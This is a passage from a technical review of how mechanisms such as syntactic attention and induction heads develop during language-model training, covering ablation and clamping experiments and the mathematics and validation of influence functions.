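| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

The models penalized for syntactic attention throughout training never showed the sudden improvement in grammar. They still scored above the 50% expected from guessing, and Chen and colleagues accept that models eventually develop other ways to represent some grammatical abilities. Syntactic attention was therefore necessary for the usual level of grammatical ability, but some ability developed without it. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only three models per setting.

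The models rewarded for syntactic attention had even worse loss than the penalized models, but their grammar scores held up. Worse loss alone therefore does not explain why grammar scores dropped under the penalty.

The penalty may still have been too broad. It discouraged all attention between syntactically related words, which are often adjacent, and the penalized models attended less to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. A penalty on attention to nearby but unrelated words would help separate the effect of syntactic attention from that of attention to nearby words.

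In models penalized to block syntactic attention, loss dropped sharply at around 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop, as the models got better at using longer stretches of context. Chen and colleagues conclude that this strategy normally competes with syntactic attention.

The outcome depended on when the penalty ended. When it ended after 3,000 steps, syntactic attention developed sooner and more strongly than usual, although the small advantage in loss had disappeared by step 300,000. When the penalty lasted much longer, syntactic attention never rose suddenly. Models performed worst when the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was developing. Temporarily blocking a mechanism can therefore have lasting effects that depend on the timing of the block.

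### Supplying parts of an induction circuit

Researchers can also supply part of a mechanism and see how the rest develops. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, did this with two-layer, attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then repeated one of them. The model had to give the repeated character's label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could succeed only by using the context. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, as the model guessed between the two labels it had seen, and then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

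All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some extent. Ablating the strongest one in the finished model lowered the score by about 1 percentage point, and ablating any other single head had almost no effect. The strongest head could score about 98% by itself, but the other seven together did about as well without it.

Singh and colleagues then trained the model from scratch with only one second-layer head active, repeating this for each of the eight. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full model. No particular head was necessary, and having several mainly sped up learning. How quickly each head learned alone didn't match the order in which heads emerged in the full model. The second head to emerge there was the third slowest to learn by itself.

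To explain the sudden jump, they used a technique they call clamping, which holds chosen activations at ideal values throughout training while gradient descent trains everything else. A simple case shows why this is informative. Suppose a network must learn three numbers whose product is 1, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ at a rate proportional to

$$bc\,(1-abc)$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, so progress is very slow until they have all grown. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, the rate starts at 0.9 and falls smoothly as $a$ approaches 1. A sudden drop in the loss can therefore come from several parts that would each develop smoothly if the others were already in place.

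Singh and colleagues clamped different parts of the induction circuit, keeping one induction head:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a sudden drop |
| Attention to the preceding item | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Sudden drop, less than half as long |
| Copying | The first-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop about a quarter as long |
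| The first-layer step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| The first-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

They concluded that the jump comes from three interacting parts: passing each character forward to its label, matching the repeated character to its earlier occurrence, and copying the label to the output. These correspond roughly to the three quantities that Muşat and colleagues later derived for their minimal model.

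Changing the data provided a further check. Adding either more kinds of character or more labels delayed the jump. With the other parts clamped, more kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. This makes the division into parts more convincing, because each part responds to the data as expected from its proposed function.

In an ordinary run, however, copying also seemed to appear suddenly when Singh and colleagues corrected the attention pattern at each checkpoint and measured the resulting loss. Copying had to develop alongside the other parts in that run, so its growth reflected their delays as well as how hard copying was to learn.

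Clamping also has side effects. Inserting a finished first layer didn't work well, because the second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same initial parameters. The researchers therefore set activations directly, but their version of the first layer also kept separate two kinds of information that the ordinary model has to disentangle, which made the task somewhat easier. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the preceding item slowed learning severely, possibly because some of those heads normally help with copying.

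The experiments explain how an induction circuit develops when a task requires one. They can't show whether a language model needs induction heads, because a model trained on ordinary text has many other ways to reduce its loss.

### Removing the reward for copying

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in language models. They distinguished extractive tasks, whose answer appears in the prompt, from abstractive ones, whose answer the model has to produce itself. One abstractive task is to continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads might underlie most in-context learning. If abstractive learning depends on these heads, it should be worse when they can't develop.

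Blocking induction heads directly proved difficult. When Şahin and colleagues penalized the heads' attention pattern, the pattern weakened, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset the parameters of any head that came to resemble an induction head in a 160-million-parameter model, the model formed about three times as many of these heads as usual. As long as copying reduced the loss, training produced some way of doing it. Something similar may have happened in BERT, where some grammatical ability survived a penalty that also targeted attention patterns.

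They therefore removed the reward for copying. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. It leaves out of the loss every position $j$ in the set

$$M = \{\,j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j\,\}$$

In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", the second "sat" doesn't count towards the loss because "cat sat" has already occurred, but it stays in the model's input.

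Şahin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way on 41.7 billion tokens, 31.7% of which were excluded from the loss. At the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of an ordinary model trained on the same data. Only one of its 128 attention heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

In a control run, the researchers masked the same number of positions at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model, so training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the HAPAX model's low accuracy.

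They then tested 34 abstractive tasks, giving five examples in each prompt, and repeated the comparison with 2.8-billion-parameter models:

| Average accuracy | Ordinary, 1B | HAPAX, 1B | Ordinary, 2.8B | HAPAX, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| All tasks, right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 18.4% | 30.3% |
| Word forms and meanings | 30.3% | 39.8% | 36.1% | 41.8% |
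| Translating words | 4.3% | 6.1% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| Classifying whole passages | 39.2% | 9.4% | 41.2% | 23.2% |

The second row is included because some tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model can do well by copying a label from the examples. In sentiment classification, the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model scored 65% on standard prompts but only 3% when the right label was missing. Removing the right label also biases the test, because every example then steers a copying model towards a wrong answer. The tasks on word forms, word meanings and translation allow a fairer comparison, because leaving out the right answer made almost no difference to either model. The HAPAX models did better on these tasks at both sizes.

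Abstractive ability also appeared at about the same point in training with and without HAPAX, which is good evidence that it doesn't require the usual sudden formation of many strong induction heads. Two more 1-billion-parameter runs with different seeds showed similar patterns, though the larger comparison used one run of each kind.

Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to a sudden jump in a loss-based score for in-context learning, but the HAPAX results show that this jump mostly reflected copying. The score jumped in the ordinary model but gradually got worse in the HAPAX model. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only from tokens that a model couldn't predict by copying, the jump disappeared in the ordinary model as well.

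Function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the demonstrated task, still developed under HAPAX, and ablating them reduced abstractive performance. Yin and Steinhardt had speculated that induction helps models learn these heads. If so, much weaker induction is evidently enough.

Under HAPAX, all of the training signal came from tokens that the model couldn't predict by copying, compared with 68% in the ordinary run. The extra practice on these tokens could have improved abstractive ability enough to hide some harm from losing induction heads.

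The masking rule also rewards the opposite of copying. At every position that counts toward the loss, any token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token is wrong, so a head can reduce the loss by finding such tokens and lowering their logits. Of the ten HAPAX heads that matched earlier text most closely, six lowered the correct token's logit in the repetition test, compared with two in the ordinary model. Part of the induction mechanism may have survived with its effect reversed, so the experiment is a better test of whether models need copying than of whether they need to match earlier text.

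A stricter version of HAPAX also masked repetitions of similar tokens, such as the same word with and without a leading space. This removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and reduced random copying by 89%. Average accuracy on the standard abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, about half that of the ordinary model, although translation improved to 7.9%. Either abstractive learning needs some of the copying that remained under the milder version, or the stricter rule removed too much useful training. The random-masking control can't be used to tell which is true, because it matched only the milder version and stopped after 5,000 steps.

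### Giving copying to a separate module

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, kept the reward for copying but gave the model an easier way to do it. They added a module that compares the current position with every earlier one and adds up the scores of positions holding the same token. The model's prediction for token $v$ is then

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

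where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual prediction, $p_{\text{copy}}$ comes from the new module, and the model sets $\lambda_t$, the weight given to copying, at each position. Nobody told the model when to copy, and training used only the ordinary loss on $p$.

Godey and Artzi counted a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score was above 0.3. On repeated random sequences with 128 tokens in all, their 1.7-billion-parameter copy-paste models had 4 such heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

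The copy-paste models still copied better. With inputs of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention had an average loss of 13.8 on the repeated half, worse than the 10.8 it would get by treating every token as equally likely. The corresponding copy-paste model predicted the repeated half almost perfectly. A model can therefore copy well without a dozen induction heads if it has another way to copy.

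However, that route is similar to an induction head. The module also uses queries and keys to find an earlier token, then raises that token's probability. To continue a repeated "A B" correctly, it needs a key at B that contains information about A, which must still come from the rest of the network. The experiment seems to have moved the last step of the induction circuit into the new module rather than replacing the whole algorithm.

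The module also changed how the network learned. In an ordinary model, the gradient has to pass back through an output layer that is much narrower than the vocabulary. In a 135-million-parameter model, this layer converts 576 numbers into scores for 49,152 tokens, and more than 99% of the gradient's magnitude is lost on the way back. The copying module gives the gradient a second path, where much less of it is lost, especially near the beginning of a text.

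Godey and Artzi ran two experiments to test how much this path matters. Blocking gradients from the module to the rest of the network removed most of the improvement. Models that read text as bytes, with a vocabulary of only 257, showed no improvement from the module, as expected if its main benefit is to avoid the narrow output layer. The copy-paste models also became better at predicting tokens that they didn't copy.

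There may therefore be fewer induction heads either because the module made them redundant, as Godey and Artzi suggest, or because the stronger training signal changed how the whole network developed. Counting induction heads in the models with blocked gradients would help to distinguish these explanations. Counting them across several seeds would also help, since the researchers repeated training with different seeds only for their 135-million-parameter models.

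### When the behaviour survives

A behaviour that survives a block may still depend on the mechanism in an ordinary model. To find out, researchers also need to ablate the mechanism in the ordinary model:

| | Behaviour develops without the mechanism | Behaviour doesn't develop without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ablating the mechanism in the ordinary model harms the behaviour** | The ordinary model uses it, but training can produce a substitute | The ordinary model uses it, and training produced no adequate substitute |
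| **Ablating it has little effect** | The ordinary model doesn't need it, or has duplicates | The network needed it only while learning, or the block damaged something else |

Copying belongs in the top left because induction heads contribute to it in ordinary models, but a separate module can do much of the copying instead. A single second-layer head in the small transformers belongs in the bottom left because other heads can replace it both during and after training. The class-selective neurons in the early and middle layers of image classifiers belong in the bottom right because they mattered mainly at the start of training.

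The distinction matters most for HAPAX, where abstractive learning survived but may have developed differently. Şahin and colleagues found some evidence of this when they ablated previous-token heads, the first half of the standard induction circuit. Removing the top two reduced the ordinary model's in-context accuracy almost to zero. Removing these heads did less damage in the HAPAX models, which the researchers attribute to a more distributed way of learning from context.

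Previous-token heads also have uses outside the induction circuit, so this result doesn't show that the ordinary model needed induction heads for abstractive tasks. Yin and Steinhardt addressed that question more directly by ablating induction heads, and found that larger models had little need for them. However, their ablations test what finished models use, while HAPAX tests what models need in order to learn.

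## Influence functions and how far they can be trusted at scale

Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for copying from almost a third of all tokens and trained a new model to see what changed. Measuring the effect of each document in a training set this way would take one run per document, which is infeasible for a large model. Influence functions estimate that effect from the trained model, without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017.

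### From retraining to a formula

Suppose training finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss on $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes the example completely. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\epsilon$

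$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla L(z_i,\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

$$H\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0 \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. The parameters move furthest where the loss curves least. Multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the estimated shift from removing $z$, and the chain rule turns this into a change in any smooth output $\phi$:

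$$\Delta\phi \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Researchers usually choose $\phi$ to be the loss on a test sentence, called the query. A positive score then means that removing $z$ would increase this loss.

A one-parameter model illustrates the formula's accuracy. It estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 by minimizing the average of $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$. The minimum is at 3, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the number 6 is $3-6=-3$. The formula predicts that removing 6 shifts the estimate by $-3/4 = -0.75$. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −1. The formula underestimates the shift by 25% because it uses the curvature of all four examples, although only three remain. With 1,000 examples, the error would be only 0.1%.

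If the query is the loss on the number 5, the formula adds another approximation by treating that loss as a straight line. It predicts a rise of 1.5, but the true rise is 2.5.

### Redundant parameters and damping

Now let the same model have two parameters and use their sum, $u+v$, as its estimate. Its Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has no inverse because the loss has no curvature in the direction that raises $u$ and lowers $v$ equally. Removing 6 lowers the best value of $u + v$ by 1, but nothing determines how $u$ and $v$ divide that change. Large networks have a huge number of such directions, which also lower their local learning coefficients.

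The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. The predicted shift in the sum becomes

$$-\frac{1.5}{2+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ this is −0.71, and with $\lambda=1$ it is −0.50. Damping splits the change equally between $u$ and $v$, which is the smallest change that has the required effect, and then shrinks it more as $\lambda$ grows.

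Damping alone may not be enough. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out, developers typically stop training before a network reaches a minimum, so the loss can curve downwards in some directions. Researchers therefore replace $H$ with the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i^\top H^{\text{out}}_i J_i$$

where $J_i$ describes how the model's logits on example $i$ change with its parameters, and $H^{\text{out}}_i$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those logits. The usual language-model loss never curves downwards in the logits, so $G+\lambda I$ always has an inverse. In exchange, $G$ leaves out any curvature that comes from the logits themselves bending as the parameters change.

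### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, describe the main ways around this:

| Method | What replaces the Hessian | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing; an example scores highly if its gradient points the same way as the query's | None |
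| TrackStar | Average products of compressed gradients, from both training examples and queries | One pass over the training data |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | One pass |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC, with the amount of curvature measured again along each of its directions | Two passes |

In a linear layer, the gradient for the weights is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC treats these two as statistically independent, which lets it approximate the layer's whole curvature matrix from one matrix for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 5.6 trillion to 10 million. K-FAC also ignores curvature that involves two different layers. TrackStar is cruder, but it suppresses gradient directions common to most queries, which would otherwise dominate every score.

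Storage also limits the use of influence functions at scale. Each new query needs the gradient of every training example, so researchers must either recompute the gradients each time or store them. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports that one example's gradient takes up 162 MB for GPT-2 and 62.4 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model. Storing the larger model's gradients for a million examples would take about 62 petabytes.

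Random projections can shrink gradients while roughly preserving the similarities between them. Heo and colleagues choose the directions to keep rather than drawing them at random. They use EK-FAC to select a large set of candidate directions, then find the combinations of these along which the training gradients vary most. For each gradient, they store only the sign of its coordinate along each combination, plus one scale per layer module. This reduces the 62.4 GB to about 116 KB. Processing takes a quarter of a second per example on one GPU, or almost three days for a million examples.

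Heo and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on random subsets of its data and checked how well influence scores predicted the ranking of the outcomes. With 96 KB per example, their compression method did better than rival methods with 1,536 KB. For models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, retraining would have taken too much compute, so they checked only that the compressed scores gave rankings similar to those from uncompressed EK-FAC. On GPT-2, compressed scores that agreed more closely with EK-FAC also predicted the retraining outcomes better. But if EK-FAC is wrong about a 32-billion-parameter model, a faithful compression of it will be wrong too. The examples also came from fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than the trillions of tokens used to train the base model.

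### What the shortcuts cost

To measure the damage from each approximation, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, used networks small enough for them to calculate the full Hessian. They trained these networks on 1,617 small images of handwritten digits. For each setting they ran about 5,000 retrainings, using 100 random halves of the data and 50 seeds for each half. They then replaced the exact Hessian with one approximation after another, down to K-FAC, and recorded how much worse the scores became at predicting the outcomes. These are the results for an eight-layer network:

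| Approximation | Share of curvature error, 10 epochs | Share of lost predictive accuracy, 10 epochs | Share of curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Share of lost predictive accuracy, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton matrix instead of Hessian | 4% | 72% | Under 0.1% | 5% |
| Ignoring curvature between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| EK-FAC's fixed directions within a layer | 30% | −2% (a slight gain) | 51% | 9% |
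| K-FAC's estimate of curvature along them | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

More accurate curvature generally gave better scores, but the largest errors in curvature didn't always harm the scores most. Using the Gauss–Newton matrix barely affected the scores at the end of training and affected them most near the beginning, when the network still made large errors on its training data. This is a problem for studying how a circuit formed, because the relevant checkpoints may be the ones where the standard approximation is least reliable. However, the networks were tiny, and the measurements were noisier early in training.

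Sindlinger and colleagues found little difference between K-FAC and EK-FAC in language models. Both methods put a similar share of relevant sentences in the top ten, about 56% on average. This test is much coarser than predicting the result of retraining, which may explain why EK-FAC's correction seemed to matter less.

### A small push is not the same as retraining

Even with perfect curvature, the damped Gauss–Newton calculation doesn't estimate what would happen if someone retrained a network without an example. Juhan Bae and colleagues worked out what it does estimate in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They called it the proximal Bregman response function. For a model with trained parameters $\theta^s$, it is the solution of

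$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The term $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on example $i$ has moved from the trained model's output. For squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two. The last term, with the damping $\lambda$, keeps the parameters close to their trained values $\theta^s$. As Barez and colleagues explain, both penalties are zero at $\theta^s$ and never negative, so the trained model is a minimum of this objective even if training stopped early. This removes the main mathematical objection to using the formula on networks that have not finished training.

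It also changes the meaning of the result. The calculation starts from the trained model, makes it slightly worse on one example, and changes everything else as little as possible. For the mean of four numbers, the full solution without damping at $\epsilon=-1/4$ is 2, the same as retraining gives. For a language model, the calculation and retraining can give different results. A model retrained without certain documents might form its induction heads later, or in another layer. The calculation can't show this because it starts from a model that already has these heads.

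### Chance, groups and the order of the data

Retraining is itself noisy. Hong and colleagues cite work by Bruno Mlodozeniec and others (2025) showing that much of the error attributed to influence functions comes from randomness in initialization and training. Suppose removing a document raises the loss on a query by 0.001 on average, but the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. Making the average difference twice its standard error would take 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it. A mismatch between one influence score and one retrained model is therefore weak evidence about either. This is why researchers usually test influence scores by removing large groups of examples and averaging over seeds.

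Groups of training examples raise a different problem, because the formula adds their individual scores even when their real effects don't add up. In the first example, the number 3 has no influence, since removing it from 1, 2, 3 and 6 leaves the mean at 3. The formula therefore predicts a shift of −0.75 from removing 3 and 6 together, the same as from removing 6 alone. The true shift is −1.5, because once 6 is gone the mean is 2, and removing 3 lowers it further. Documents that teach the same skill can similarly mask one another's importance, as backup heads do under ablation. Hong and colleagues note an earlier finding that group scores often rank effects correctly even when they are far off on the size of those effects.

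The formula also doesn't account for the order of the training data. Suppose a model's only parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number it is trained on. If the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and then 6, it ends at 4.06, or at 2.13 without the 6. If the order is reversed, it ends at 1.75, or at 1.38 without the 6. The 6 therefore adds 1.94 in the first order and 0.38 in the second. Averaged over all possible orders, it adds 1.06.

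The average describes how this data affects models in general, but a circuit in one model depends on that model's training run. Biderman and colleagues cite MAGIC, a method Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, as an example of work that holds the training run fixed.

An older method, TracIn, also follows a single run. Every time the model trains on example $z$, TracIn calculates how much that step changed the loss on the query $z'$, and adds up the results:

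$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \eta_t\,\nabla L(z',\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

This counts the immediate effect of each step but not how later steps strengthen or erase it. In the halfway example, each later step halves the effect of earlier ones. Methods that unroll the training run also account for these later changes. Sindlinger and colleagues expect these methods to match retraining more closely, but left them out of their experiments because they scale poorly to many queries.

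### Do the top-ranked sentences contain the right thing?

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) brought influence functions to large language models, using EK-FAC on models with up to about 50 billion parameters and examining the training passages ranked most influential. Reading these passages can suggest what a model learned from, but a passage may look relevant without having mattered, or may have mattered for a different feature that tends to accompany the one of interest.

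Sindlinger and colleagues built a test with a known answer:

1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and removed every sentence they could find that contained it.
2. They trained one GPT-2-style model on the whole corpus and another on the filtered one.
3. They kept the test questions that only the model trained on the whole corpus got right, since it had presumably learned these from the removed sentences.
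4. They ranked millions of training sentences by influence on each question and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

Each grammatical question compares a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The ranking used the difference between a training sentence's influence on the correct sentence and its influence on the incorrect one, which should cancel out anything the two sentences share. For factual questions, the ranking compared the right answer with wrong ones. The largest model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, and a separate model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

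| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Top-ten precision of influence | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98% | 91% | Up to 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 59% | 45% | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 86% | 54% | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexives ("himself") | 75% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
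| Facts, general corpus | 19% | 15% | Up to 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 21% | 17% | Up to 26% | Worse |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Keyword search was easily the best on reflexives because the correct and incorrect sentences differ in the word that identifies the relevant examples. Several of the precision figures are based on few questions: 52 facts for the general model and 261 for the Wikipedia model, at most 46 questions for words such as "anymore", and at most 87 for quantifiers after "there".

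A low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean that influence functions failed, because many of the other top-ranked sentences were related to the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn that the pronoun must match the boy. For facts, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things involved, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. The model may have learned some answers by associating "Paris" with capitals in general.

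Other high rankings look like artefacts. About a fifth of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as a place name and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues blame their practice of scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight. Their test can't separate useful indirect evidence from mistakes, because it classifies a sentence only by what it contains. It also used only one seed.

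### Retraining without the influential sentences

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested directly whether such sentences matter. They trained five models of about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and calculated influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they discarded every sentence that contained it, took the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and trained new models without those 60,000. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words.

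Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Each new model had the same starting parameters and data order as the model it was compared with, which reduces chance differences between runs. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon but only 0.3 points on the others.

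This is the strongest evidence that influence functions find data a model actually learns from, and it suggests that some of the apparent misses in Sindlinger and colleagues' test were real. It doesn't validate the scores of individual sentences, since Dai and colleagues removed 60,000 at a time. The largest losses also tended to come from phenomena that the original models had barely learned, including one where the original accuracy was 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

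Removing influential sentences did more harm than removing 60,000 randomly chosen sentences that contained the phenomenon itself. This does not show that direct examples matter less, because those sentences were not selected for their influence, and the comparison covers only the five phenomena with enough of them.

The method has done worse in fine-tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage this behaviour and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

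The rankings still identified good places to intervene, even though the formula failed to predict what removing the selected examples would do. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the answers in those examples as refusals, the models declined more often, and the effect was larger than from rewriting random examples. Rewriting the answers in the opposite way made the models decline less often.

Several differences could explain why removal worked for Dai and colleagues but not for Luo and colleagues. Dai and colleagues' models learned grammar entirely from the corpus under study, over 40 passes through it. Luo and colleagues started with pretrained models that may already have been able to decline, and so may have learned less from the fine-tuning examples. Dai and colleagues also measured influence on the difference between two nearly identical sentences, whereas Luo and colleagues used the probability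 of whole answers, which depends on much besides whether the model declines.

### Influence as a covariance

Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian. Instead of a single set of parameters, they use a probability distribution over parameter settings, concentrated where the loss is low. Let $\beta_i$ be the weight on example $i$, normally 1. The influence on an output $\phi$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial\beta_i} = -\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,\phi)$$

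where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. More weight on the example makes settings with a high $\ell_i$ less probable. If $\phi$ also tends to be high at those settings, its average falls.

For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the distribution is a bell curve centred on 3 with variance 1/4. The covariance between $\theta$ and the loss on the number 6 is −0.75, so removing 6 should lower the estimate by 0.75, the same amount the classical formula gave. The covariance also exists when parameters are redundant, because calculating it requires no inverse.

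*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) estimates the covariance by sampling parameters around a checkpoint, as researchers do for the local learning coefficient. An adjustable term pulls the samples back towards the checkpoint, and its strength plays a similar role to damping. The method needs no preparation but takes more computation per query, so it suits a few hundred passages at many checkpoints better than a whole corpus at one.

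It also inherits the sampler's weaknesses. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B the usual settings produced samples far from the trained model. Lee and colleagues used language models of at most 14 million parameters, which Ji and colleagues did not test.

### Influence that changes during training

Classical influence functions give one score for the whole of training. Lee and colleagues predicted from singular learning theory that influence should vary as a model learns, and change most around a transition. Suppose the distribution is split between an old solution $U$ and a new one $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance between the losses on examples $i$ and $j$ is then the average covariance within each solution plus

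$$\pi_U\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})$$

where $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ under the old solution, and so on. The product $\pi_U\pi_V$ is largest, at 1/4, when the two solutions are equally probable. If the new solution lowers the loss on one example by 0.4 and on another by 0.5, this term peaks at 0.05, and the two examples appear to help each other. If it lowers the first by 0.4 and raises the second by 0.5, the term is −0.05 and they appear to interfere. When induction heads form, predictions of "Dursleys" and of "Potter" after "Mrs" should show this kind of interference, because copying improves one and harms the other.

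Lee and colleagues first tested the idea on a small linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network separated animals from plants before it separated mammals from birds. The example "dog" helped it with "sparrow" while it was learning what animals have in common, but made "sparrow" harder later, when it had to tell mammals from birds. The influence peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction.

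Retraining the network without "dog" gave similar curves, as did an exact mathematical analysis of the network. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers showed results for the sampler settings that best matched retraining. But they also removed "dog" for 100 epochs at a time, which made "cat" harder to learn at around epoch 3,000 and easier at around epoch 6,000. The effect of an example therefore depended on when the network saw it. Damped classical influence, recalculated throughout training, showed the same reversals, so they don't depend on the Bayesian method.

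Lee and colleagues measured the average influence between types of token in Pythia-14M. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon began to interfere with each other. Tokens that completed a repeated pair of tokens began to influence one another more strongly at step 128. This stronger influence lasted for about 30,000 steps and then weakened.

Lee and colleagues interpret the second result as the formation of the induction circuit, but step 128 is suspiciously early. Pythia had trained on only about 0.3 billion tokens by then, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads formed after 2 billion. Pairs of tokens that repeat within a passage are often common pairs, such as the parts of a word, and a model can learn to predict those without using the earlier occurrence.

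A further experiment avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues trained their own version of Pythia-14M, saved it every 100 steps, and used sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared any tokens, so they had only the repetition in common. The influence between repeated halves rose suddenly, while the influence between first halves stayed low. This is good evidence that the measure detects a shared copying mechanism. But the measure didn't give advance warning, because the attention scores of the future induction heads began to rise slightly earlier.

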